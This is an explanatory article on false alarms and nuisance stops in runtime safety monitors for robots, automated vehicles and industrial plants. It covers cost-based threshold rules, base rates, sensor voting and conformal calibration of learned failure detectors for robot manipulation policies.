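# False alarms and unneeded stops in robots and automated vehicles: the cost of cautious fallback triggers

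## What an unneeded stop is and how to weigh it against a missed danger

Many robots and automated vehicles carry a runtime monitor, a program or circuit that checks the machine while it works. When conditions seem to go beyond what the normal controller can handle, the monitor switches the machine to a simpler, safer behaviour called a fallback. This is usually a stop, though some machines pull over or ask a person for help instead. The range of conditions the controller can handle is the machine's operating envelope. For road vehicles, the usual term is operational design domain, which covers things like weather, time of day and type of road. A monitor can stop the machine unnecessarily or let it continue into danger. Designers can make one mistake rarer by accepting more of the other, and they can work out the right balance fairly exactly if someone is willing to put a number on how bad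 each mistake is.

A warehouse cart with a laser scanner on its front carries boxes down an aisle. Once a second, a monitor turns the latest scan into a score that rises with the evidence that a person is in the way. When the score reaches a trigger threshold chosen by the designers, the cart brakes and stays stopped until a worker walks over and releases it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, gives the same rule in symbols. The alarm comes at the first time step t at which the score s_t is at least η_t, a threshold that may itself change as the task proceeds. The rule is the same whether the score comes from a distance in metres or a large neural network.

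A cart that stops in an aisle is mostly just in the way, but a car that stops on a road can still be involved in a crash, and that risk depends heavily on where it stops. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. A vehicle falls back to this state when a failure keeps the automated system from driving reliably or when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. The rules also define a remote assistant as a person elsewhere who does not drive the vehicle but can advise it in a situation it cannot manage or alert it that it needs to fall back.

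### False alarms and nuisance stops

An unneeded stop is either a false alarm or a nuisance stop. In a false alarm, the monitor triggers when the condition it exists to detect is absent. For example, the cart might stop because low sun glances off a pallet in plastic wrap and the scan resembles a pair of legs. In a nuisance stop, the monitor correctly detects the condition, but stopping makes no one safer. This happens if the cart stops because a worker is inside the two-metre zone that the designers wrote into the monitor, but she is stacking a shelf and the cart has plenty of room to pass. The opposite error is a missed condition, a real departure from the operating envelope that does not trigger the fallback, such as a patch of oil on the floor that the scanner cannot see.

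Fire detection gives a harder example. In oil, gas and chemical plants, a spurious trip occurs when a safety system activates without the event that should activate it. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* lists sunlight reflections and welding flames among the causes. Either can shut down the plant, and the shutdowns look the same from the control room. The reflection causes a false alarm because the detector registers a flame where there is none. The welding torch causes a nuisance stop because the detector correctly registers a flame, but one that doesn't require a shutdown. A more accurate sensor would prevent the false alarm, but it would only detect the torch more reliably. Changing the shutdown condition helps with the torch, for instance by muting the detector in a bay where someone holds a welding permit, but a muted detector could miss a real fire.

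Even this depends on how the designers worded the condition. The torch causes a nuisance stop if they specified "flame", but a false alarm if they specified "uncontrolled fire". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) draws the boundary differently. Its *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) defines a false alert as one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor, and a nuisance alert as one that is inappropriate or unnecessary but comes from a system working as designed. By these definitions, an alert caused by sunlight on a healthy detector would be a nuisance alert. The difference has little effect on what aircraft designers must do, since the rule requires them to minimise the effects of both (FAA, 2022), but it matters a good deal when comparing false-alarm rates between industries.

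Industries also disagree on whether an unneeded stop is a serious fault. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, classes a spurious activation as a safe failure because it normally leaves the plant in its safe state. Lundteigen and Rausand note that OREDA, a reliability database for the offshore industry, classes it as critical because it reduces availability, the share of intended operating time in which the machine is working.

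Besides lost production, spurious trips can cause stress on components and hazards while the plant restarts, according to Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*. Some activations are immediately dangerous, such as when an airbag inflates in a car that has hit nothing. IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for every safety function. According to Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, engineers often ignore this requirement because they focus on the chance that the function will fail to act, and because the standard gives no formula for the spurious trip rate.

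### Moving the threshold

The usual way to think about the threshold comes from signal detection theory, which began with electronic signals in the 1950s and then spread through psychology and medicine. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains it with eye pressure. In its example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either group, so no cut-off avoids both errors. A clinic that treats everybody at 30 or above will treat some healthy people and send some sick ones home. If it lowers the cut-off to 20, it will send fewer sick people home but treat more healthy ones.

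The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate (the share of real dangers that raise an alarm) against the false-alarm rate (the share of normal cases that do) for every possible threshold. At its lower left end, the threshold is so strict that the machine never stops, and at its upper right end, the machine always stops. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, so each further gain in detection brings more false alarms than the one before. Swets and colleagues give a mammography example in which a more lenient threshold raises detection from 80% to 95% and false alarms from 20% to 50%. This means finding 15 more cancers in every 100 women who have cancer, and giving 30 more of every 100 healthy women a scare and further tests.

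Moving the threshold only changes the designer's position on the curve, and getting a better curve requires better evidence. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* measures the quality of evidence with d′ (d-prime), the distance between the average score in danger and the average score in normal conditions, divided by the spread of the scores. A stronger signal or less noise raises it. If the cart's scores follow two bell curves of equal spread with a d′ of 2, a threshold halfway between them catches 84% of dangers at a false-alarm rate of 16%. A stricter threshold can reduce false alarms to about 2%, but detection then falls to 50%. If adding a heat camera raises d′ to 3, the cart can catch 84% of dangers at a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

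Better evidence has produced this kind of gain in practice. In a study that Swets and colleagues describe, six general radiologists read mammograms unaided, then read them again months later with a checklist of image features and a statistical estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, their detection rate rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept the same detection rate and cut false alarms from 20% to 8%. Someone still has to decide how to divide the improvement between more detections and fewer false alarms, and the ROC curve can't settle that because it doesn't show how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

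### The cost rule

Let p be the probability, given the current score, that the danger is real. Let c_s be the cost of an unneeded stop and c_m the cost of a missed condition. If the machine carries on, its expected cost is p × c_m. If it stops, its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_s. Stopping is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × c_s is less than p × c_m, which rearranges to:

p > c_s / (c_s + c_m)

If a missed danger and an unneeded stop are equally bad, the machine should stop when danger is more likely than not. If a missed danger is 999 times as bad, the machine should stop whenever the probability of danger is above one in a thousand, and nearly all the stops near that threshold will be unneeded. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule and an example from banking, where a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely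 legitimate.

Elkan also warns against measuring the costs from different starting points. That mistake is easy to make here because a justified stop takes just as long as an unneeded one. If a stop costs T and an accident costs H, then stopping costs T whether or not the danger is real, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × H, so the machine should stop when p exceeds T/H. This is the same rule, with c_s equal to T and c_m equal to H − T, the harm minus the cost of the stop that would have prevented it. Subtracting T makes little difference when accidents are far worse than delays, but it matters for a robot whose worst failure is dropping a cup.

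Few monitors produce an honest p. Most produce a score of some kind, and for these the rule has a second form. Write π for the base rate, which is how often the dangerous condition occurs, whatever the monitor does. By Bayes' theorem the odds of danger after seeing a score are the odds beforehand, π / (1 − π), times the likelihood ratio: how probable that score is in danger, divided by how probable it is in normal conditions. Put that into the cost rule and the machine should stop when:

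P(score | danger) / P(score | normal) > ((1 − π) / π) × (c_s / c_m)

Stopping should require stronger evidence when danger is rarer, and weaker evidence when a miss would do more harm. Swets and colleagues give the same expression, with the benefits of correct decisions added, and its value is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold. If danger and safety are equally likely, and getting the dangerous cases right matters twice as much, the best slope is 1/2. That point is well up the curve, on the flatter part where the threshold is lenient.

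The threshold that gives the most correct answers may not give the best overall result, because some errors are worse than others. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *“Utilizing” Signal Detection Theory*, simulated a decision-maker who earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 15 for a false alarm but only 1 for a miss. The most accurate threshold gave 84% correct answers and 7.1 points per decision, while a stricter one gave 82% and 7.5 points. For a safety monitor, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the best threshold is more lenient than the most accurate one.

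If nobody will say how bad a missed danger is compared with an unneeded stop, a designer can choose a tolerable false-alarm rate and accept whatever detection rate results. Conformal calibration is one way to do this. It sets the alarm threshold from scores on held-out normal runs so that the false-alarm rate on similar runs stays below the chosen level. The choice of level still implies a judgment about the relative harm of the two errors.

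### A fleet in round numbers

In a hypothetical example, a fleet of cars drives 10,000 vehicle-hours a day, and each car's monitor makes one check a second, for a total of 36 million checks a day. Only one normal check in a million produces a false alarm, but that still adds up to 36 false alarms a day. A real event, one for which a car should stop, occurs once in 5,000 vehicle-hours, or twice a day. The monitors detect 95% of these events, so they raise an average of 1.9 true alarms a day. Their precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 1.9 out of 37.9, or about 5%.

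The problem is the base rate, because these monitors are already implausibly good. If scores follow bell curves of equal spread, the fleet's two error rates require a d′ of about 6.4, compared with about 1.6 for the radiologists with their checklist. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made the base-rate argument about software that detects computer break-ins. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred. At that rate, every car in the fleet would raise a false alarm about every hundred seconds. Swets and colleagues cite a worse case, in which the FAA considered a detector for plastic explosives in luggage. It detected 95% of explosives and had a 5% false-alarm rate, but was estimated to raise five million false alarms for each true one in normal service.

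Training can make a network greatly overestimate the probability of danger. Because real dangers are so scarce, engineers often train the network on equal numbers of dangerous and normal scenes. Suppose such a network gives a 99% probability of danger on one check in the invented fleet. If each real event occupies a single check, only one check in 18 million is dangerous, and correcting for that with Elkan's formula lowers the 99% to roughly one in 180,000. An engineer who applied the cost rule to the uncorrected 99% would overstate p by a factor of about 180,000.

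A monitor whose alarms are false nineteen times in twenty can still be worth having. This one causes 36 unneeded stops a day across the fleet and prevents 1.9 misses, so it is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 19 times as much harm as an unneeded stop. At ten minutes a stop, that threshold is a little over three hours of one car's time, and any event that could injure someone is far worse than that. Judging the monitor by accuracy would lead to the opposite conclusion, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would make only two errors a day, all of them misses, compared with 36.1 for this one.

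Precision, however, is an average over all alarms, while a decision about the threshold concerns only the alarms that the change would add or remove. Suppose a more lenient threshold raises detection from 95% to 99% and increases false alarms tenfold to 360 a day. The fleet then makes 324 more unneeded stops a day and catches 0.08 more real events, or about one every twelve days. Each extra danger caught therefore requires about 4,000 extra stops, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than losing about four weeks of a car's time. A collision with a pedestrian is obviously worse than that and a scraped kerb is not, but a single monitor often guards against both.

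When missed failures do little harm, false alarms can outweigh a monitor's benefits. *RESCUE* (2026) made this comparison for a monitor that halted and reset simulated robot arms when they seemed to have stopped making progress. Nobody could get hurt, so it counted only what it took to get the task done. With one robot controller, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but the resets would have helped overall only if the false-alarm rate had stayed below 1.01%. The actual rate was 7.25%, so the arms would have done better without the monitor. With another controller, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

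In the invented fleet, 36 false alarms at ten minutes each take six hours out of 10,000, or 0.06%. That figure measures only the fleet's own availability and leaves out the time other road users lose. Suppose a car stops in the single lane of a street that carries 600 vehicles an hour. In ten minutes, a hundred vehicles come up behind it and wait an average of five minutes each, so other people lose 500 minutes while the fleet loses ten. If all 36 stops went like that, other people would lose 300 hours a day on top of the fleet's six. False alarms can burden other people at airports too. Swets and colleagues report that a pilot who responds to a wind-shear alarm by circling before landing can put the controllers of a busy airport under extra strain for several hours.

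Stopping may itself cause an accident. Let q be the chance that stopping leads to an accident as bad as the one the monitor is there to prevent, say because a lorry runs into the back of the car. The expected loss is then T + q × H if the machine stops and p × H if it carries on, so it should stop only when p exceeds T/H + q. Placing a higher value on human life shrinks T/H towards zero but does not change q. However bad the accident would be, a car should not stop to avoid it if stopping is more likely to cause an equally bad one. For the 324 extra daily stops under the lenient threshold, the chance of a real event was about one in 4,000. If one such stop in a thousand caused an equally bad crash, these stops would do more harm than good.

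### Several alarms in a row, or two sensors out of three

A designer who cannot improve the sensor can make the machine wait for confirmation. Under a persistence requirement, the cart stops only after, say, three successive scores above the threshold. If the errors on successive checks were independent, requiring two in a row would turn a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand into one in a million. But at one check a second, requiring three in a row delays the stop by two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres. The machine is also more likely to miss a brief danger. If each check catches a real event with 95% probability, independently of the others, an event that lasts for only three checks triggers the stop 86% of the time.

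Errors on successive checks are seldom independent, because sunlight on a pallet that looked like a pair of legs a second ago is still there at the next check. Suppose that each of the fleet's 36 daily false alarms begins with one high score, and that a false high score has an even chance of still being high at the next check. Then a quarter of them last for three checks, which leaves nine stops a day where the independent calculation predicts almost none. The delay is two seconds either way. A more refined scheme multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive scores and stops the machine when the product is large enough, so one very strong score stops it at once, while doubtful scores have to accumulate. But simple multiplication also assumes independence, so it counts the same patch of sunlight as new evidence every second.

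Process plants apply the same idea across sensors. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, three sensors measure the same thing and the safety system acts when any two signal a trip. A single sensor can therefore fail silently without disabling the protection, or trip falsely without shutting down the plant. The table uses the formulas in Ye, where λ is the rate at which a single sensor trips falsely, D is how long it then stays out of action before repair, and β is the share of false trips that have a common cause and affect all the sensors together. The last column is an invented example with λ at 10 per million hours, D at 24 hours and β at 10%.

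| Sensors that must agree | Can fail silently | Can trip falsely | Spurious trip rate | Trips per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 | 0 | λ | 10 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 0 | 2λ | 20 |
| 2 of 2 | 0 | 1 | 2(1 − β)²λ²D + βλ | 1.0 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 6(1 − β)²λ²D + βλ | 1.0 |

Adding a second sensor that can stop the plant on its own makes the plant safer against silent failures but doubles its unneeded stops, the same trade-off as on an ROC curve. Two-out-of-three voting partly avoids this trade-off because the extra sensors bring extra evidence. The factor of six arises because any of the three sensors can trip first, and either of the other two can then trip before the repair is finished. If the sensors were wholly independent, voting would cut spurious trips about 700-fold. In the example it cuts them tenfold, and practically all the remaining trips come from the common-cause term,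 βλ. More sensors of the same kind in the same place would barely change that, but sensors that work on different principles might, by lowering β.

The formulas in the table cover sensor malfunctions. For events outside the sensors, such as the sun's reflection and the welder's torch, Lundteigen and Rausand add a separate term that does not include the number of votes. If all three detectors face the same glare, all three respond. The term is the rate of such events times the probability that the safety function works when called on. Under this formula, the plant keeps running through the glare only if the safety function has failed, in which case it would not respond to a fire either.

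## Learned manipulation robots: alarms calibrated on successful runs

Many laboratory robot arms learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task, such as folding a towel, a hundred times or more, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements from camera images. Roboticists call the trained network a policy. Its operating envelope is roughly the set of situations that resemble the demonstrations, which nobody can write down as a list of conditions.

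The ways a policy can fail are just as hard to list. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, describe a policy that had to put a square nut on a peg. In different runs it dropped the nut early, dropped it late, left it tilted on the peg or never picked it up. Failed runs can also damage the robot, so researchers prefer not to collect hundreds of them. Many failure detectors therefore learn only from successful runs. They score how far the current run departs from a normal one, and designers set the alarm threshold so that few successful runs would cross it. A false alarm here is one raised during a run that would have succeeded.

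### Nineteen runs and a threshold

The usual way to set that threshold is conformal calibration. The engineers first collect N successful runs that played no part in training the detector. They compute the score at every moment of each run and keep only the highest, because a single moment above the threshold is enough to raise the alarm. Then they choose a target α, the share of successful runs that may raise a false alarm, and sort the N maxima from lowest to highest. The threshold is the maximum with this rank, rounded up to a whole number:

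(N + 1) × (1 − α)

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot, with 19 successful calibration runs per task and a target of 5%. The rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima, and the alarm goes off when a new run scores above it.

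This gives 5% because, if the next successful run and the 19 old ones all took place under the same conditions, each of the twenty is equally likely to contain the highest score. The new run therefore has a one in twenty chance of beating the other 19. The result depends only on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the runs would not change the probabilities. It does not depend on how the scores are distributed, or even on whether the score is any good.

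Nineteen is also the smallest number of runs that works for a 5% target. With 18, the rule gives 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 values. In general, the lowest false-alarm target that N runs can support is 1/(N + 1), which is 9.1% for ten runs and 12.5% for seven.

With a false-alarm limit of 5% per run, a robot that completes 500 successful runs a day can still average 25 false alarms a day. If ten more runs fail and the detector catches every one, 25 of the day's 35 alarms are false, which is the base-rate problem again. To reduce the allowed average to one false alarm a day, the engineers would need a limit of 0.2% and at least 499 successful calibration runs.

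The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the engineers collect only one. If their 19 runs are unusually smooth, the threshold will be too low. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% if all 19 maxima fall in the lower 90% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.9 to the power of 19, or about 14%. So roughly one in seven teams that follow the procedure correctly would get more than 50 false alarms a day.

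### Sentinel and FAIL-Detect

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, an influential early system that runs two detectors side by side. The first detects erratic behaviour. Generative policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. Each time, Sentinel samples many possible plans and measures how much the new batch differs from the previous one where they overlap. It adds up these differences during the run, so an arm that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right builds up a high total. Sentinel raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs.

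An arm can also fail while moving smoothly, for example by placing an object in the wrong spot. For these cases, Sentinel sends video of the run, with a prompt about whether the robot is making progress, to a vision-language model, a general AI model that can answer questions about images. GPT-4o, which Agia and colleagues used for most of their tests, took 14 seconds on average to reply. They accepted the delay because a robot that is stuck or drifting usually needs less urgent attention than one that is moving erratically.

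In a simulated task in which two mobile robots closed a box, Agia and colleagues calibrated the first detector on 50 successful runs. It caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. Adding the video check raised these figures to 100% and 13%. The video check helped more in other simulated tests, where most failures were of the calm kind. The first detector alone caught 44% of them, and the pair caught 93%, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate. On a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel flagged all ten failed runs and one of ten successful ones, on average 9.6 seconds into the run. The real-robot threshold came from only ten successful runs, too few to support a 5% guarantee.

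Because the score is a running total, it is low early on even in a run that is going badly. A fixed threshold has to be higher than the total for a complete successful run, so the alarm tends to come late. Xu and colleagues measured this delay when they ran Sentinel's first detector on the simulated nut task. Successful runs took about 151 time steps, but the detector raised its alarms at step 352 on average, when anyone watching would already have known the run was failing.

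Their own system, FAIL-Detect, uses a threshold that changes during the run. They divide the successful runs into two groups. From the first group they compute the average score at each time t, written μ(t), and a scale s(t), which can allow more room at moments when normal runs vary more. For every run in the second group they find the largest amount by which its score departs from the average, measured in units of s(t). The appropriate quantile of these largest departures is h, and the threshold is:

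threshold(t) = μ(t) + h × s(t)

The threshold can then be high while the gripper closes on an object, when even successful runs look uncertain, and low while the arm moves through empty space. Since h comes from each run's worst moment, the false-alarm limit still applies to the whole run. When Xu and colleagues gave Sentinel's first detector this kind of threshold, its average alarm on the nut task came at step 119 instead of step 352. Alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings, but accuracy fell in some.

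Results for the surgical robot were also mixed. With a single fixed threshold, Huang and colleagues caught 306 of 320 failures and had false alarms in two of 80 successful runs. A time-varying threshold produced no false alarms but caught only 280 failures. The drop from two false alarms to none is too small to tell whether the improvement is real, but the 26 additional missed failures are harder to attribute to chance.

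FAIL-Detect also replaced the score, using a network that learns to turn familiar camera images and joint positions into ordinary random noise. Unfamiliar inputs produce improbably large noise values, and their size is the score. It takes about 0.04 seconds to compute, compared with 1.45 seconds for Sentinel's comparison of 256 sampled plans. Xu and colleagues calibrated on 747 to 989 successful runs per task for their main simulated policies, and on 14 to 30 for a real two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone, for which guessing gives 50%. The best result for each task averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real robot.

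### Unfamiliar scenes and failing runs

The FAIL-Detect score measures how unfamiliar a scene is, but a policy can often succeed in an unfamiliar scene. When Agia and colleagues changed the size and shape of the box in the simulated task, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. They tested three detectors that compared the camera images with those from the calibration runs, and each raised a false alarm in every successful run. In familiar scenes, the same detectors had raised false alarms in only 2% to 5% of successful runs.

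As with the welding torch, these were nuisance stops if the monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar scenes, and false alarms if it is meant to detect failures.

Some failures, such as a needle slowly slipping out of a surgical gripper, may look like a successful run in any single image. Huang and colleagues found that the FAIL-Detect score, applied to the robot's wrist camera, caught only four of 20 such slips, while their own score caught all 20. Their score comes from a network that learns what the camera normally shows a moment later, given the last few images and the movements the policy has commanded. The score rises if the gripper moves and the needle doesn't follow as expected.

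In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) saw both problems in a single run. They scored recordings of a two-armed robot handling data-centre cables while a technician steered it from more than 7,000 miles away. Three abandoned attempts to grip a cable did no harm but raised the score, because such attempts were rare in the training data. Later the robot dropped the cable, and the score fell back to normal once the cable was out of view, because a robot with empty grippers looks much the same whether it has finished the job or failed.

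#### Why FIPER waits for two signals

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tried to distinguish failure from mere novelty by requiring two kinds of evidence. Their system, FIPER, raises an alarm only when the robot observes something unusual and its policy is also uncertain about what to do. Either condition alone could cause a false alarm, because the policy may be able to handle an unusual scene, and brief uncertainty also occurs in successful runs, partly because the human demonstrators did the task in different ways.

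For the first signal, FIPER compares the outputs of two networks that receive the policy's internal summary of the camera image. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns from successful runs to reproduce the first network's output. The outputs match on familiar scenes and tend to differ on new ones, so FIPER uses the size of the difference as the novelty score.

For the second signal, FIPER samples a batch of possible plans and sorts the predicted positions of the robot's hand into small cells of space. It then computes the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of plans in each cell. If half the plans fall in one cell to the left of an obstacle and half in one cell to the right, the entropy is 1 bit. If they scatter evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. Measuring the spread of the plans instead could give the left-right split a high score, even though either route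 would work.

FIPER adds up each signal over a short window of recent steps, so a single odd image has less effect, as with the warehouse cart's persistence requirement. It raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds at the same time, so if each signal has a false-alarm limit of 5% on successful runs, the joint alarm's limit is also 5%. If either signal could raise the alarm by itself, the limit would be as high as 10%.

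Requiring both signals to be high misses more failures, since a failure goes undetected if either signal stays low. Römer and colleagues tested this rule and the either-signal rule on three simulated and two real tasks, using 50 successful calibration runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. With a time-varying threshold like FAIL-Detect's, the either-signal rule caught 98% of failures but also stopped 82% of successful runs. Requiring both signals reduced false alarms to 16% and detection to 72%. The alarms also came much later, at 47% of the maximum run length instead of 8%. Römer and colleagues suggest the either-signal rule for cases where a failure could injure someone or break something expensive.

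FIPER's main results use a more sensitive threshold, which treats each time step separately. It caught 91% of failures, at 30% of the maximum run length on average, but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. This threshold has no conformal guarantee. If each step of a 50-step run had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, only 8% of successful runs would finish without one. Real scores change gradually, so false alarms cluster in the same runs and more successful runs finish without one.

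The performance of a two-signal rule depends on the weaker signal. The surgical robot had a wrist camera and a fixed camera, and the fixed camera's detector caught only 46% of failures. When Huang and colleagues required both cameras to agree, they still caught only 46%, but eliminated the wrist camera's two false alarms. When they accepted an alarm from either camera, they caught 96%, with the same two false alarms as the wrist camera alone. The fixed camera therefore helped little under either rule.

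#### The 2026 detectors

The newest policies are generalists, trained on large collections of robot data to follow written instructions for many tasks. They can handle more unfamiliar scenes, so novelty is a worse predictor of failure. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, looked for disagreement between two copies of a policy trained on the same data in different orders. If both copies learned what to do from the data, they should plan similar movements even in a new scene. They are more likely to differ where the data provided little guidance.

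This detector, VFD, had a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for the FAIL-Detect score. It raised false alarms in 19% of successful runs, compared with 42% for the FAIL-Detect score and 46% for FIPER's novelty signal. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so these figures imply that VFD caught about 63% of failures and the FAIL-Detect score about 70%. VFD therefore scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms, even though it missed somewhat more failures. On the real robot, running the second copy made each round of planning about 50% longer.

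Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, went back to training on failed runs. A person labels each run as a success or a failure but doesn't mark when a failed run went wrong. Training then pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. The simplest form of conformal calibration sorts these same run maxima, so training works directly on the quantity that decides whether the alarm goes off. The threshold still comes from successful runs. The method improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7% over the best earlier detector trained on failures.

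Park and colleagues also tested the FAIL-Detect score with a generalist policy. The score's balanced accuracy was 66% on the tasks used to set it up but 55% on new ones, not much better than guessing.

The table gives the main results, but the tasks and failures differ too much for a ranking. FAIL-Detect is not included because its overall figures combine the two error rates.

| Detector and test | Successful runs for calibration | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | When the alarm came |
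|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, simulated box | 50 | 100% | 13% | 5.5 s into the run in familiar scenes, 14.3 s in unfamiliar ones |
| Sentinel, real chair | 10 | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s into the run |
| FIPER, whole-run threshold | 50 simulated, 10 real | 72% | 16% | 47% of maximum run length |
| FIPER, step-by-step threshold | 50 simulated, 10 real | 91% | 35% | 30% of maximum run length |
| VFD, generalist policies | 20 simulated, 10 real | about 63% | 19% | not given in seconds |
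| Surgical robot, wrist camera | 19 | 96% | 2.5% | 1.0 s after the failure began |
| Data-centre cables | 7 | 95% | 12% | not given |

The surgical robot has the best figures, but the researchers deliberately caused 230 of its 320 failures, for instance by forcing the gripper open or blurring the image with simulated blood. The wrist-camera detector caught 99% of these and 88% of the 90 failures that the policy produced on its own. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because two false alarms in 80 successful runs is consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 9%, or three to 43 false alarms in 500 successful runs. When Huang and colleagues retrained the detector from different random starting points, the rate averaged 4.7% over four versions, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points.

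### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal calibration limits false alarms but does not guarantee that failures will be caught, so even an alarm that fires at random can meet a false-alarm target. One alternative score that Huang and colleagues tested measured the spread of their network's predictions. With the fixed camera, it gave one false alarm in 80 successful runs, within the 5% target, but caught only five of 320 failures.

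Agia and colleagues point out that guaranteeing detection would require failed runs too. An engineer with 19 failed runs could apply the same reasoning in reverse and set the threshold just below the lowest of their maxima. A new failure of the same kind would then go undetected at most 5% of the time, but later failures may be of a kind that nobody recorded. Also, if the lowest maximum among the failed runs is below the highest among the successful ones, no single threshold can meet both 5% targets by this method.

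No single target false-alarm rate works best in every case. Xu and colleagues varied the target from 1% to 20% for one of their scores. The higher target raised weighted accuracy from 62% to 76% on the nut task in familiar conditions, but lowered it from 90% to 79% on a task where two arms passed a hammer between them and the camera had been moved. They advise a low target where false alarms do more harm and a higher one where they do less. This follows the cost rule, though they don't quantify it.

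The guarantee on false alarms holds only if new successful runs resemble the calibration runs. Xu and colleagues deliberately broke this condition on their real robot with small changes to the scene. They crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or gave the spill-wiping policy a green towel when it had trained with white and grey ones. With thresholds calibrated in the familiar setting to limit false alarms to 5%, some detectors then flagged every run, including all the successful ones.

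Xu and colleagues partly defend those alarms by arguing that the successful runs in unfamiliar settings were often slow and jerky, and that perhaps some of them should count as failures. Counting them as failures is reasonable if jerky movement is dangerous or damages the towel. Otherwise, it changes the definition of failure so that some false alarms count as correct.

FIPER's results show a milder version of the problem. Römer and colleagues averaged their figures over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%, and even the thresholds with a guarantee produced false alarms in 13% to 16% of successful runs. Most test runs took place in deliberately altered scenes, which the guarantee does not cover. The researchers also used the same successful runs to train the novelty score and to calibrate it. Strictly speaking, this breaks the guarantee too, because a network tends to give lower scores to data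 it has already seen.

Conditions can shift in ordinary use without anyone altering the scene. Ward and colleagues list hardware wear, sensor drift, and changes in the surroundings and in operators' behavior as causes. In their tests, false-alarm rates did not always match the 15% target. They suspect this was because they used only seven runs for calibration and seven for testing, so a biased selection could easily make the two groups differ. Over 32 random divisions of the data, the share of successful runs that their best detector did not flag had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

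### Recalibrating a robot in use

Ward and colleagues suggest adaptive calibration or refitting the thresholds during long deployments, but tested neither. Xu and colleagues tried a simple form of recalibration on the real robot. They calibrated separately for each new setting, using 14 to 17 successful runs from the unfamiliar settings. Most detectors did better with these thresholds than with those from the familiar setting.

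Collecting the new runs takes time, especially when the policy often fails. The spill-wiping policy succeeded in about 40% of runs with the green towel, so 19 successes would take around 48 attempts. Someone has to watch each attempt and judge whether it succeeded. Until enough successes are collected, the robot has no properly calibrated monitor, at a time when frequent failures make one most necessary.

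Recalibration can also hide a gradual fault. If a gripper wears out slowly, each new set of successful runs includes a little more slipping, so the threshold rises to accept it. False alarms stay near 5%, but the detector becomes less likely to react when the gripper drops something. Engineers could guard against this by keeping the original runs and comparing their scores with the new ones.

A monitor that is already stopping the robot also affects the data used to recalibrate it. When it stops a run early, no one learns whether that run would have succeeded, so only runs that stayed below the old threshold can enter the new calibration set. The new threshold is the maximum score from one of those runs, so it cannot be higher than the old one and will usually be lower. After several rounds of recalibration, the robot could be stopping much more often even though the robot itself has not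 changed. To avoid this, someone has to let a sample of flagged runs continue, which is easier to justify when the robot is handling a towel than when it is handling a surgical needle.

The same difficulty affects how researchers test detectors, because they can tell that an alarm was false only if the robot ignores it and finishes the run. Huang and colleagues therefore scored recordings, and replayed them at their original speed to measure the delay. Ward and colleagues also worked from recordings, and two of FIPER's five tasks reused recorded runs from Sentinel. Recordings are a sound way to count errors, but they can't show what happens after a stop, such as how long a person takes to reset the arm or whether the task can resume. The RESCUE simulations did account for resets, and in them the monitor made the robot arms less productive.

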